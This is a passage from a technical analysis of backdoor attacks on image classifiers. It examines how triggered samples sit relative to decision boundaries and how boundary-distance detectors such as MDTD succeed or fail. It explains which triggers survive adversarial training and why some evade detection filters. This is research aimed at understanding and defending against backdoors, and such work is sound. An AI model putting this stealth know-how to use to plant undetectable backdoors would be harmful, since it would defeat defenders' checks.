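Adversarial training also separates the two kinds of backdoor. Zhao and Wressnegger applied it to the full poisoned CIFAR-10 datasets, limiting the perturbation of each pixel value to 8/255. The BadNets, Trojan, clean-label and IAB triggers still worked at least 99.8% of the time. The success rates of Blend, WaNet and SSBA fell to 3.4%, 3.6% and 7.6%. In this respect, a faint whole-image trigger behaves like an ordinary adversarial weakness, which adversarial training is meant to remove.

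Their results also bear on whether triggered samples move towards the boundary when the attacker poisons fewer examples. They followed a BadNets network through training at poisoning rates of 10% and 1%. At both rates, the poisoned images came to resist the search while the clean images remained vulnerable. The poisoned images may still have been closer to the boundary at the lower rate, but the difference between poisoned and clean images didn't disappear.

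Zhao and Wressnegger repeated the division using strong image transformations instead of the search, which allows a comparison with Chen, Wu and Wang's result. One of these was RandAugment, which applies random combinations of changes such as rotations and colour shifts. On CIFAR-10, 11% of the BadNets images and 19% of the clean ones fell in the high-error group under RandAugment, compared with 1% and 91% under the search. For WaNet, the figures under RandAugment were 38% and 17%, so the poisoned images were more sensitive than the clean ones.

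Transformations therefore remove most of a patch's advantage, but they don't always make poisoned images more fragile than clean ones. Chen, Wu and Wang measured how much the hidden-layer values change, which can be a lot even when the label stays the same.

### Poisoned examples and triggered samples

Studies of which images an attacker poisons can also seem to contradict the distance measurements. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* concerns poisoned examples made from images close to a clean model's decision boundary, and training on these examples moves that boundary.

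The paper's theory makes this precise for a support vector machine, a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points on both sides. Suppose the source class fills a disc of radius $r$ around the point $\mu$. The attacker adds the trigger's change $a$ to one source image, which moves it to $p$, and gives it the target label. If $p$ is now the target-labelled point closest to the source class, the boundary lies halfway between $p$ and the edge of the disc. The average triggered sample, at $\mu + a$, is then past the boundary by

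$$\|a\|\cos\theta - \frac{\|p-\mu\| + r}{2},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and the line from $\mu$ to $p$. The paper proves that the attack's success rate rises with this quantity.

For example, suppose the source images lie between −1 and 1 on a line, the target images lie between 9 and 11, and the clean boundary is at 5. If the trigger adds 4 to every image, the average triggered source image is at 4.

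| Original position of the poisoned image | Position with trigger | New boundary | Distance of poisoned example | Distance of average triggered sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the middle of its class | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, the edge nearest the target | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Poisoning the image closest to the clean boundary puts that image farther from the new boundary, at a distance of 2 instead of 1.5, but puts the average triggered sample closer, at 1 instead of 1.5. Someone who measured only the poisoned image would wrongly conclude that triggered samples end up farther from the boundary.

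The success rate drops slightly in the experiments, as the formula predicts. On one CIFAR-10 network, choosing the poisoned images from near the clean boundary instead of at random lowered the success rate from 99.9% to 93.6% for BadNets and from 89.7% to 86.5% for a blended trigger. This is consistent with triggered samples moving closer to the boundary and some failing to cross it.

In this linear model, the average triggered sample cannot be farther from the boundary than the average clean source image, because the boundary is halfway between the disc and $p$, and the trigger moves the class average at most $\|p-\mu\| + r$ towards the boundary. Su and colleagues found much larger distances for triggered images than for clean ones, so a linear classifier with a single poisoned example probably leaves out whatever makes real networks respond so strongly to triggers.

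The paper also contains measurements from real networks, but they are distances to class centres. For each poisoned CIFAR-10 image, the researchers measured how far the original was from the centre of its own class in a clean model's hidden layer, and how far the triggered version was from the centre of the target class in the backdoored model. The two distances were negatively correlated for both BadNets and a blended trigger, meaning that images that started closer to the centre of their own class tended to end up farther from the centre of the target class.

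A sample can be far from both the centre of its region and the boundary. In the earlier picture with labels in a row and a switch at height 1, a stop sign with the yellow square is 8.9 from the typical speed-limit sign and 3 from the boundary. A clean speed-limit sign at position 3.5 is closer to both, at 1.5 from the typical sign and 0.5 from the boundary.

*The Eminence in Shadow* defines nearness to a boundary in yet another way. For two classes with average features $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, its "ambiguous boundary band" contains every feature vector $z$ that satisfies

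$$\left|\left(z - \tfrac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}\right)^\top(\mu_1-\mu_2)\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

A strip around the surface halfway between the two averages need not contain the network's actual boundary, which depends on the weights of the last layer as well as the averages.

Even if the boundary starts inside the strip, it may move out. According to the paper, the fraction of the strip outside the target region falls exponentially as the attacker relabels more examples in the strip. If the averages are at 0 and 10 and the strip runs from 4 to 6, a triggered sample at 5 starts on the halfway surface but is at least 1 from the new boundary once the target region covers the whole strip. The paper's result holds only for most of the strip, and it doesn't establish how far past the strip the boundary moves.

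### Whether a backdoor needs a large distance

Backdoors could need these large distances to work, or the distances could just be a feature of the attacks tested so far. In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied this using what they call the trigger effective radius, which is the length of the smallest change to the pixels covered by the trigger that changes a triggered sample's label. They average it over many triggered samples to get one figure for the model.

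The effective radius is at least as large as the boundary distance because it allows changes only to the trigger's pixels, while the boundary distance allows changes to any pixel. In the two-pixel classifier, the triggered sample is at $(-1, 4)$ and the trigger changes only the second pixel. Lowering that pixel by 2 reaches the boundary, so the effective radius is 2. The boundary distance is 1.79, since the shortest path to the boundary changes both pixels.

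A small effective radius is therefore good evidence for claim A, but a large one is weaker evidence against it, because changing pixels outside the trigger could reach the decision boundary over a shorter distance. This matters most for patches. If a trigger covers the whole image, the effective radius and the distance to the nearest boundary are the same.

Removing a successful trigger restores the original label, so the effective radius of a patch can't exceed the length of the trigger's change.

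Zhu, Tang and colleagues estimated the radius for ten existing attacks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient-based search restricted to the trigger's pixels. They present the radii only in charts, and the values are upper bounds, like other search results. Across the attacks, the radius had a correlation of about 0.77 with how well Neural Cleanse distinguished backdoored models from clean ones ($r^2 = 0.60$). The radius therefore varies between attacks, which is consistent with the differences between triggers in Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments. But the correlation is based on ten attacks, which also differ in ways other than their radius.

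They also report that a backdoored network often tolerates more noise on the trigger than on the features it uses for its ordinary task. They suggest this is because triggers are simple patterns, such as geometric shapes, so the network learns to accept many variations of them.

However, they found no evidence that an attack needs a large radius to succeed. Backdoors with a small effective radius can also work.

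A network can be very confident about a sample near a decision boundary, because the distance to the boundary depends on both the gap between the class scores and how quickly that gap shrinks. If the top score leads by 10 and the lead shrinks by 100 per unit of distance, it disappears within a distance of 0.1. High confidence alone therefore can't support *NCCR*'s claim that BadNets samples can be very far from the boundary.

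The averages in *Burn* and in Rajabi and colleagues' experiments describe the attacks those researchers chose to test. They are good evidence about common patch attacks with ordinary training, but they don't establish a minimum distance between triggered samples and the decision boundary for backdoors in general.

### The choice of clean images

Two researchers could measure exactly the same distances in the same model and still disagree about claim A, because "clean images" can mean different groups. Suppose a backdoored traffic-sign model has these average boundary distances:

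| Images | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Clean stop signs | 0.4 |
| Clean warning signs | 0.5 |
| Clean speed-limit signs (the target label) | 1.2 |
| Stop signs with the yellow square | 1.0 |

If the three kinds of sign are equally common, the average distance from the boundary over all clean images is 0.7. The triggered stop signs are farther from the boundary than that, and farther than the same stop signs without the square. But they are closer than clean speed-limit signs, the only clean images with the same predicted label.

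Comparing triggered samples with all clean inputs tests claim A in its usual form, because it shows whether triggered samples differ from the ordinary images the model receives. But different labels may have very different distances from a boundary. If speed-limit signs are always far from a boundary, triggered samples may be far from one simply because they are in the speed-limit region, and the trigger itself may add nothing to that distance.

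Comparing triggered samples with clean inputs of the target label removes this problem, since both groups are in the same decision region. It shows whether triggered samples lie deeper in that region than natural images do. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* makes this comparison in a t-SNE plot, where most of the poisoned examples form a separate cluster. As with the plots by Rajabi and colleagues, separate clusters don't establish which group is closer to the decision boundary.

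*NCCR* compares triggered inputs with the same inputs without the trigger, which keeps the content of the picture fixed. This is the right test for the argument that a triggered sample must be at least as far from the boundary as its clean version if the trigger also works on every nearby input. But it can't separate the trigger's effect from the difference between the two regions, or claim A from claim B. For example, if clean stop signs were 0.9 from the boundary before the attack and backdoor training reduced this to 0.4, most of their difference from the triggered signs would come from the change in the clean ones. Detecting that change requires measuring the same clean images in a model without a backdoor.

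Zhao and Wressnegger's traffic-sign results suggest that this can matter a lot. When they trained on unpoisoned data, 49% of the images fell in the high-error group, compared with 95% of the clean images when the data contained the SSBA attack. Part of the increase may come from the threshold between the groups, which their method sets separately for each dataset. If the rest reflects a real change in distance, the single clean average per dataset in *Burn* could be misleading.

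## Whether the target label's boundary is tangent to those of other labels

No published work appears to measure whether a target label's boundaries are tangent to those of other labels (claim C), or to state the claim in that form. Several studies support similar but weaker claims.

Someone who calls the boundaries "tangent" could mean any of the following:

- Contact: the target region shares a stretch of boundary with every other region.
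- Near-alignment: the target's boundaries with different labels face almost the same way, so together they form an almost flat wall.
- True tangency: two of these boundaries meet at a point and have the same tangent plane there.

The earlier picture of traffic signs in a row shows all of these at once. If the model outputs "speed limit" for everything at height 1 or more, the target region has a single flat floor that continues straight from above the warning signs to above the stop signs. But that picture assumes a perfectly sharp switch, and a real network's scores change continuously.

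*Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* uses lines tangent to two clusters of data to work out where a poisoned example can lie while a straight boundary still separates the two classes. This analysis has only two labels, so there is no second boundary for the target label's boundary to touch.

### Where three labels tie

Take the target label $T$ and two other labels, $k$ and $j$. The target's boundaries with $k$ and $j$ can meet only where all three labels tie for the highest score. If the scores are smooth there, the directions perpendicular to the two boundaries are

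$$v_k = \nabla(f_T - f_k), \qquad v_j = \nabla(f_T - f_j).$$

When neither gradient is zero, the boundaries are tangent exactly when $v_k$ and $v_j$ are parallel. Otherwise they cross, and the angle between the gradients is

$$\theta = \arccos\frac{v_k^\top v_j}{\|v_k\|\,\|v_j\|}.$$

Near 0°, the edge of the target region is almost flat. Near 180°, the surfaces are also almost tangent, but the target region is a thin wedge between the other two regions.

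For an input with $n$ values, a three-way tie must satisfy two equations, so the ties usually form a set of dimension $n-2$. Exactly parallel gradients require another $n-1$ equations, one more than the remaining dimensions can satisfy, so two smooth boundaries without any special structure have no points of tangency. The boundaries may become tangent at isolated moments as training gradually moves them, but the next change to the weights would normally undo this.

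Subtracting the two gradients shows what the special structure would have to be:

$$v_k - v_j = \nabla(f_j - f_k).$$

If $v_k$ and $v_j$ are parallel, the right-hand side is parallel to them or zero. So either the boundary between $k$ and $j$ is also tangent to the other two, or the scores for $k$ and $j$ change at the same rate in every direction at that point.

The scores $f_A = -x_1^3$, $f_B = x_1^3$ and $f_T = x_2$ are an example of the second kind. The target region is everything above the curve $x_2 = |x_1|^3$. Its boundaries with A and B meet at the origin, and both are horizontal there. They are tangent only because the scores for A and B have zero gradient where they tie. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce that, since it rewards a network for scoring the two labels differently.

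The two-pixel classifier from the discussion of distances is more typical. Its scores are $f_A = -x_1$, $f_B = x_1$ and $f_T = 2x_2 - 3$, and all three labels tie at $(0, 1.5)$. The gradients of $f_T - f_A$ and $f_T - f_B$ are $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, 2)$, so the target's boundaries with A and B meet at an angle of 53°.

Now let the target score respond five times as strongly to the trigger pixel:

| Target score | Point where the labels tie | Angle between the target's boundaries | Distance from the clean point $(-1, 0)$ to the target region |
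|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_2 - 3$ | $(0, 1.5)$ | 53° | 1.79 |
| $10x_2 - 3$ | $(0, 0.3)$ | 11° | 0.40 |
| $10x_2 - 15$ | $(0, 1.5)$ | 11° | 1.59 |

If the multiplier is $s$, the angle is $2\arctan(1/s)$. A stronger response to the trigger brings the boundaries closer to a single plane, but the angle never reaches zero. In the last row, the boundaries nearly line up without moving much closer to the clean data, so claim B and near-alignment are separate matters.

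Near-alignment also depends on the units. If we measured the second pixel in units five times as large, $2x_2 - 3$ would become $10x_2 - 3$, and the same classifier would have an angle of 11° instead of 53°. An angle from a hidden layer is therefore hard to interpret, as a distance is, because both depend on the units. Exact tangency does not, because no change of units can make two crossing surfaces tangent.

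### Networks with flat pieces

Many of the networks in these experiments use the ReLU activation function, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Their scores are linear on each of many small pieces of the input space, so the boundary is flat within a piece and can bend only where two pieces join. At a bend, the boundary usually has no single tangent plane.

Inside a piece, two flat boundaries that are tangent at one point must coincide throughout the piece, so $f_T - f_k = c\,(f_T - f_j)$ for some constant $c$. If $c$ is negative, the target's score can never be higher than both of the others, so the target has no region in that piece. If $c$ is positive but not 1, either $k$ or $j$ has the higher score everywhere on the far side of the boundary from the target, so the other has no region there. If $c$ is exactly 1, $k$ and $j$ tie everywhere in the piece.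 None of these cases looks much like a backdoor whose target region meets two ordinary regions along a smooth boundary.

A ReLU network can still have nearly aligned boundaries, as the two-pixel classifier does.

### Maps of the target region

Contact is easier to establish, but it isn't specific to backdoors. In a linear classifier with ten labels and 3,072 input values, every region normally touches every other. If the ten weight vectors are linearly independent, every possible list of scores is produced by some input, including lists where a given pair of labels ties for first place. The speed-limit and stop regions are separated in the clean picture only because the signs are lined up in one dimension. But the input where two labels tie may look nothing like a photograph, so contact is more interesting near real images.

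Triggered images in *Burn* tend to return to their source label, which suggests that the target label's boundary is tangent to those of other labels. However, a search that moves in steps could jump over a thin region between the target and source regions.

*Model X-ray* (Su et al.) provides more visible evidence by mapping the predicted labels on 20 flat slices of each model's input space, with 10,000 grid points per map. In backdoored models for CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the target label surrounded the clean images' regions, and its average share of the map reached 80% to 90% for some attacks. Labels that share a border on a slice also share one in the full input space, so the maps support the claim that the target label's region touches those of other labels, up to the resolution of the grid.

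Su and colleagues also compared poisoning rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% on CIFAR-10, and the effect became stronger as the rate increased. When an attack had several target labels, those labels shared the surrounding area. Two whole-image triggers didn't follow the pattern. With WaNet, the clean labels took up more of the map than in a clean model, perhaps because the attack makes clean images more robust. With the blended trigger, labels were not clearly more concentrated than in a clean model. Su and colleagues suspect that blending doesn't create a shortcut to the target label.

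The maps extend far beyond the photographs because Su and colleagues lengthen each axis in both directions. If each extension is five times the spread of the three images, the triangle between the images takes up only about 0.4% of the map. Many of the other points would have impossible pixel values, such as a brightness below zero. A target label that covers 85% of such a map may therefore cover much less of the space near real images.

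*The Eminence in Shadow* predicts a more local change, in which the boundary moves just enough to include the triggered samples and most of the boundary between clean labels stays where it was. Few clean images lie in the region that changes label, so the model's accuracy on clean images barely drops. Since the paper's attack moves triggered features to where several classes meet, the target region would border several labels there. This prediction is compatible with the maps, because the boundary can change a little near the data and a lot far from it.

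Neither result is evidence of tangency. A map can also misrepresent the angle between two boundaries, because it shows only how they cut the slice. Suppose an input has three values, and two boundaries are perpendicular to $(1, 0, 10)$ and $(0, 1, 10)$ respectively. The boundaries meet at only 8°, but on a slice with the third value fixed they appear to meet at 90°. If they are instead perpendicular to $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(1, 0, -1)$, they meet at 90° but look parallel on the same slice. A smooth border around the clean labels on one of Su and colleagues' maps could therefore have a sharp crease in the full space.

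### Shared directions in *Odyssey*

*Odyssey* is the largest study of boundary directions. Edraki and colleagues assembled 3,460 models, about half of them clean, with over 1,000 each for handwritten digits (MNIST), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the backdoored models, they poisoned 15% to 20% of the training images. The triggers included 47 patterns, mostly covering 1% to 3% of the image and often at random positions, and colour filters that alter the whole image.

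They first used DeepFool to estimate the average distance from clean validation images to the nearest boundary. They did the same for models from a backdoor-detection contest run by NIST, the American standards institute. In the mixed attacks, some labels share a target, some have their own, and some don't change.

| Models | Clean | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST contest | 5.73 | 3.44 | – | – |
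| MNIST | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.974 | 0.973 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.269 | 0.243 | 0.285 | 0.270 |

Many-to-one backdoors reduced the average distance on every dataset, by 40% in the contest models but by less than 3% on CIFAR-10. Many-to-many backdoors increased it by about 6% on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Edraki and colleagues suggest that in those cases the small share of triggered examples kept the network from learning an overly complicated boundary. The distances are to the nearest boundary of any label, so they are only indirect evidence about claim B and no evidence about the boundaries' directions.

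To study the direction of the change that DeepFool found for each image, the researchers scaled the change to length 1. They treated the resulting vector as perpendicular to the boundary, which is exactly right only if DeepFool found the nearest boundary point. For each CIFAR-10 model, they put 6,000 of these vectors in a matrix and computed its singular values. Each squared singular value is the amount of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions.

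In the two-pixel classifier, suppose the target's boundaries meet at 53° and we take one arrow from each. Then 80% of the arrows' total squared length lies along the trigger pixel and 20% along the other pixel. If the boundaries meet at 11°, the shares are 99% and 1%. A set of arrows with one dominant direction therefore suggests that the boundaries are well aligned.

In Edraki and colleagues' plots, the singular values drop faster after the largest one in backdoored models than in clean ones, for both many-to-one and many-to-many attacks. They conclude that a backdoor creates a dominant direction. However, they also report that, compared with clean models, the first 100 directions account for 3% more of the total "energy" for many-to-many attacks but 2% less for many-to-one attacks.

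If energy means the squared singular values, the many-to-many figures imply a stronger leading direction. The later values are smaller relative to the first, yet the first 100 together have more energy, so the first must have grown. The many-to-one figures don't imply this, because the later values are smaller relative to the first but the total energy is also smaller, so the first value could have stayed the same or shrunk. Edraki and colleagues take the 2% drop in energy as a sign that many-to-one attacks make the boundary slightly more curved. The evidence for alignment is therefore weakest for the attacks in which a single target region would have to border all the others.

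Their detector also gives a way to estimate the alignment. It looks for a single change of fixed length that alters the labels of at least half the validation images, and it usually found one for backdoored CIFAR-10 models but not for clean ones. The length was 10, compared with an average boundary distance of 0.894 for many-to-one models. If both figures use the same pixel scale and the boundary is flat, a step of 10 crosses it whenever the shared direction is within about 85° of the perpendicular. A random direction would typically be 89° away. So the shared direction is much better aligned than chance, but the boundaries need not be close to parallel.

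The arrows also come from different parts of the input space, and many of them may point at boundaries that don't involve the target label. In the two-pixel example, the clean point $(-1, 0)$ is closest to B, so its arrow runs along the first pixel and contains no information about the target's boundaries. Even if the arrows to two of the target's boundaries are parallel, those boundaries may never meet, or may bend and meet at a steep angle. *Odyssey* therefore gives some support for near-alignment but none for true tangency.

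*Cassandra* predicts that a smaller universal perturbation will fool a backdoored model than a clean one. This could happen because the backdoored model's boundaries are better aligned or because they are closer to the images. Dividing an image's shortest distance to a boundary by its distance along the shared direction would help distinguish these explanations. If the boundary is flat, this ratio is the cosine of the angle between the shared direction and the perpendicular to the boundary. In the two-pixel example, the clean point's shortest distance to the target region is 1.79 and its distance along the trigger pixel alone is 2, so the angle is 27°. With the stronger target score $10x_2 - 3$, the angle is 6°.

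### The backdoor hyperplane

Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022) argue in *Training with More Confidence* that the neurons responsible for a backdoor form a single flat classification surface for inputs of every affected label. This is the closest published statement to claim C.

Their illustration uses inputs with three values, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and a trigger that sets $z$ to $z_t$, so every triggered input lies on the plane $z = z_t$. Their theorem is that if an attack always works and the model has no other triggers, the region of triggered inputs is a single hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it.

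Triggered inputs form a hyperplane if the trigger fixes one value, such as the single grey pixel that Wang and colleagues used on handwritten digits. A 3 by 3 patch on a colour image with 3,072 values fixes 27 of them, so the triggered inputs form a flat set of dimension 3,045, whereas a hyperplane would have dimension 3,071.

The larger difficulty is that the plane contains the triggered samples but isn't the boundary of the region around them. If the target region were this plane, with no thickness, every triggered sample would be at distance zero from the boundary. That can't happen in a network with continuous scores, because if the target label's score is clearly the highest at one input, it is also the highest at all sufficiently close inputs. The distances in *Burn* confirm that triggered samples lie away from the boundary.

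We could repair the picture by thickening the plane into a slab, but the theorem doesn't establish that the slab's faces are flat. If both were, the target's boundaries with different labels would lie in the same plane and be tangent wherever they met. In the two-pixel classifier, though, the target region has a crease where A and B tie, because the target score has to exceed only 0 there and $|x_1|$ elsewhere.

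Wang and colleagues support their argument with measurements of neurons in a CIFAR-10 network. They used a training method that confines the backdoor to particular neurons, and found that the trigger pushed those neurons into the positive range of ReLU, where the output equals the input. This makes the network's response to triggered inputs closer to linear. But the boundary lies somewhere between clean and triggered inputs, which may be where these neurons switch on and the response stops being linear.

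Their defence resets neurons that are almost always in the linear range and removes suspicious training examples. On average, it lowered the success rate of standard poisoning attacks by a factor of about 55 compared with undefended models. This is good evidence that such neurons carry the backdoor, but it doesn't show that the boundary is flat, because resetting a neuron removes everything it does.

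In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues describe a hyperplane with backdoor behaviour on one side and clean behaviour on the other. They also formally define it as lying inside the target region, which would mean it isn't a boundary. In either case, it can't be the target label's whole boundary, because when the target label is "speed limit", clean speed-limit signs have that label but are on the clean side.

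A plane that separates triggered from clean images may also be unrelated to the model. If a corner pixel is dark in every clean image and the trigger turns it white, the plane where that pixel is at half brightness separates the two groups before anyone trains a network.

The study's two main measurements are called "orthogonality" and "linearity", terms that sound relevant to claim C. Orthogonality is the angle between two gradients with respect to the network's weights, one for clean examples and one for triggered ones. It describes how much learning one task interferes with learning the other, and has no direct connection to the angle between boundaries in the input space. Linearity measures, layer by layer, how well a linear function predicts the change in outputs when Gaussian noise is added to the inputs of the neurons that carry the backdoor. It is the $R^2$ of a linear regression,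 where 1 is a perfect fit.

| CIFAR-10 model after 100 epochs | Linearity | Angle between weight gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.47 | 42° |
| BadNets | 0.99 | 79° |
| Blend | 1.00 | 73° |
| WaNet | 0.82 | 65° |
| SIG (striped pattern) | 0.77 | 72° |
| Composite (combination of ordinary features) | 0.68 | 43° |

High linearity would make each of the target label's boundaries flatter, but flat boundaries can meet at any angle. The two-pixel classifier is perfectly linear, and its boundaries meet at 53° or 11° depending on the target score.

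Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues is evidence against reading the linearity score as a sign of one surface shared by all labels. They trained attacks that affect only one source label. If the score depended on a shared surface, it should have fallen sharply, but for patch triggers it stayed between 0.95 and 0.99.

### A direct test

The angle is measurable with tools that researchers in this area already use. They would need pairs of networks with the same architecture, starting weights and order of training images, where only one network in each pair has a backdoor. For each pair, they could proceed as follows:

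1. Choose the target label $T$ and two other labels, $k$ and $j$, and start from a clean image of label $k$.
2. Search for a nearby point where all three labels tie. If $r$ is the column of gaps $f_T - f_k$ and $f_T - f_j$, and $G$ is the matrix with rows $v_k^\top$ and $v_j^\top$, then each step moves the image by $-G^\top(GG^\top)^{-1}r$.
3. Check that the pixel values are valid and that no fourth label has a higher score.
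4. Compute the angle between $v_k$ and $v_j$, and record the distance from the original image.
5. Repeat with the same image and labels in the clean network, and with three labels that aren't the target in the backdoored one.

On the two-pixel classifier, a single step from $(-1, 0)$ reaches the tie at $(0, 1.5)$. In a deep network, the search would need several steps, as DeepFool's does. If the network uses ReLUs, the researchers should also compute the angle at several points around each tie, because the gradients can change abruptly from one linear piece to the next.

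The clean network is an essential baseline, because two of a label's boundaries are not perpendicular by default. In a linear classifier whose weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the boundaries meet at 60°. If the target's weight vector is three times as long as the others, the angle between its boundaries falls to 26°. A backdoor might reduce the angle simply by making the target score steeper, so it would help to also report the lengths of the gradients.

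If searches near real images found three-way ties with the target label much more often in the backdoored networks, this would be evidence that its boundary has more contact with those of other labels. A fall in the typical angle between the boundaries, for example from 60° to 20°, would suggest that they are nearly aligned. To be tangent, they would need angles that shrink to zero as the search becomes more precise.

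The search is least reliable where the boundaries are most nearly parallel. It inverts the matrix $GG^\top$, and for gradients of equal length, the ratio of that matrix's largest to smallest eigenvalue is 3 when the gradients are 60° apart, 100 at 11° and about 13,000 at 1°. When the ratio is high, small errors in the scores can cause a large error in the next step. Researchers who discarded failed searches could therefore exclude the cases closest to tangency.

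## Detecting backdoors from boundary distances, and how detection fails

Some published detectors check individual inputs or training images and rely on triggered ones lying unusually far from the boundary, contrary to claim A. Others check the model, and most of these rely on clean images having an unusually short or uniform route to the target region, which is close to claim B. No published detector depends on whether boundaries are tangent. Both kinds do well against common patch attacks but miss some triggers, and the input filters raise more false alarms than their headline scores suggest.

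### Flagging inputs that lie too far away

Rajabi and colleagues' filter, MDTD, runs while the model is in use. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target label, only some clean inputs. The filter works as follows:

1. Estimate the boundary distance of each clean input. For images, they used 500 clean inputs.
2. Compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances.
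3. Choose the highest acceptable false-alarm rate $\gamma$ and set $\alpha = \sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{erfc}^{-1}(\gamma)$. A normally distributed value lies more than $\alpha$ standard deviations from its mean with probability $\gamma$.
4. Estimate the distance $\delta$ of each new input, and discard the input if $|\delta - \mu| > \alpha\sigma$.

For a false-alarm rate of 15%, $\alpha$ is 1.44. If clean distances average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the filter discards inputs closer than 0.31 or farther than 0.89.

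The table gives the results of the iterative gradient search for the same six triggers and five image datasets as the certified radii.

| Dataset | Hardest trigger, share caught | Other five triggers, share caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets, 92.8% | 99.9–100% | 3–6% |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets, 70.9% | 95.4–100% | 13–17% |
| Traffic signs | L2 inv, 66.1% | 78.9–100% | 9–19% |
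| House numbers | BadNets, 88.6% | 88.8–100% | 10–17% |
| Flowers | BadNets, 4.4% | 58.9–100% | 13–15% |

On the flower photographs with the BadNets square, the filter caught 4.4% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 13.2% of clean ones, so it did worse than flagging images at random. Rajabi and colleagues suggest that the white square is hard to tell apart from white flowers. This explanation doesn't account for the near-invisible L2 inv trigger, which was the second hardest to detect on this dataset.

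The spread of the clean distances may explain both. When clean distances vary widely, a filter can miss triggered samples even if they are much farther from the boundary on average. In the same researchers' certified radii, the BadNets flowers were on average about five times as far from the boundary as the clean ones, but the clean radii varied so much that the BadNets average was only 0.9 standard deviations above the clean mean. The average was 1.3 standard deviations above it for the L2 inv flowers and 3.4 for the blended ones. A filter with a cutoff of 1.44 standard deviations would miss most of the BadNets flowers, many of the L2 inv flowers and few of the blended ones.

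Detection depends as much on the choice of search as on the trigger. For the L2 inv trigger on traffic signs, the iterative gradient search caught 66% of triggered images, but HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's outputs, caught 7%. Rajabi and colleagues also tested graph classifiers, where the search changes the numbers attached to each node. On a set of chemical compounds labelled toxic or non-toxic, the one-step gradient search caught 25% of triggered graphs with a false-alarm rate of 16%, while the iterative search caught all of them with a rate of 13%. The iterative search also caught 96% to 100% of triggered graphs on the other three graph datasets, and raised no false alarms on one of them, a set of scientific collaboration networks.

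The audio classifier recognized ten spoken commands, such as "yes" and "stop". The filter's target false-alarm rate was 15%, but it flagged 20% to 22% of new clean clips. Judging by its published scores, it caught about 82% of triggered clips.

Rajabi and colleagues compared MDTD with four other filters on 30 combinations of image dataset and trigger. They report that MDTD scored highest in almost all of them, but it came first in 20 when the best of its three searches is counted for each combination. It lost most of the others to a filter that detects unusual frequencies in the image and does not use the decision boundary. That filter was nearly perfect on images of house numbers but flagged every clean image of a flower. It also needs the whole training set, which users of a downloaded model rarely have.

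### When triggered inputs are rare

Suppose 1% of inputs are triggered, and a filter catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 triggered ones and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged inputs, or about 15%, are triggered.

| Share of inputs that are triggered | Share of flagged inputs that are triggered |
|---|---|
| 10% | 67% |
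| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

If 1% of inputs carry a trigger, the filter can wrongly flag no more than 0.9% of clean inputs if at least half of its flags are to be correct. MDTD's false-alarm rates on images were mostly above 10%. At its detection and false-alarm rates for the BadNets square on CIFAR-10, only about 4% of the flagged inputs would carry a trigger.

The score that Rajabi and colleagues report does not reflect this problem. They call it the $F_1$-score, but it combines the share of triggered inputs caught with the share of clean inputs passed, and neither share depends on how rare triggers are. The usual $F_1$-score replaces the second share with the share of flagged inputs that are triggered. The filter in the example scores 0.92 by their formula and 0.26 by the usual one.

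Whether this makes a filter useless depends on what happens to flagged inputs. A photo-sorting service can send 5% of its images to a slower check, but a car that ignored 5% of road signs would be unsafe.

### Thresholds on one side and on both

A filter that discards only samples far from the decision boundary will miss triggered samples at ordinary or short distances, such as the WaNet traffic signs in Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments or samples from backdoors with a small effective radius.

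A two-sided filter also discards inputs that lie unusually close to the boundary. To see the drawback, suppose clean distances follow a normal distribution, and triggered distances have the same spread but a different average. The table compares two filters that each flag 5% of clean inputs.

| Average distance of triggered samples | Caught by one-sided filter | Caught by two-sided filter |
|---|---|---|
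| 3 standard deviations above clean | 91% | 85% |
| 2 standard deviations above clean | 64% | 52% |
| Same as clean | 5% | 5% |
| 2 standard deviations below clean | 0.01% | 52% |

The two-sided filter catches many more triggered samples near the boundary but fewer of those far from it. A defender could avoid this loss by keeping the original upper cutoff and adding a lower one, but then 10% of clean inputs would be flagged instead of 5%. If 1% of inputs are triggered and lie 3 standard deviations farther out, the share of flagged inputs that are actually triggered falls from about 16% to 8%. The extra false alarms are clean images close to a boundary, which are often ambiguous and may be the ones the user most wants an answer on. Neither filter can distinguish triggered samples from clean ones at the same distances.

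Rajabi and colleagues give MDTD a two-sided rule, although they argue only that triggered samples lie farther from the boundary, and their bound on the false-alarm rate covers only the upper tail. The lower cutoff may never flag a sample. In their certified radii, the standard deviation of the clean values is larger than the mean on all five image datasets. For traffic signs, the mean is 0.308 and the standard deviation is 0.326, which puts the lower cutoff at −0.16, below any possible distance. If the searched distances vary as much, the filter is one-sided in practice. A defender who wants a working lower cutoff could instead set both cutoffs at percentiles of the clean distances, such as the 2.5th and 97.5th.

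### Flagging inputs whose label survives

*Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler test that doesn't estimate a distance. The method computes one universal perturbation from 300 clean images, adds it to each new input and compares the model's labels before and after. It flags the input as triggered if the label stays the same and accepts it as clean otherwise. Once the perturbation has been computed, each check takes only two predictions.

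They tested small patches, some of them quite faint, on three datasets:

| Dataset | Triggered images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
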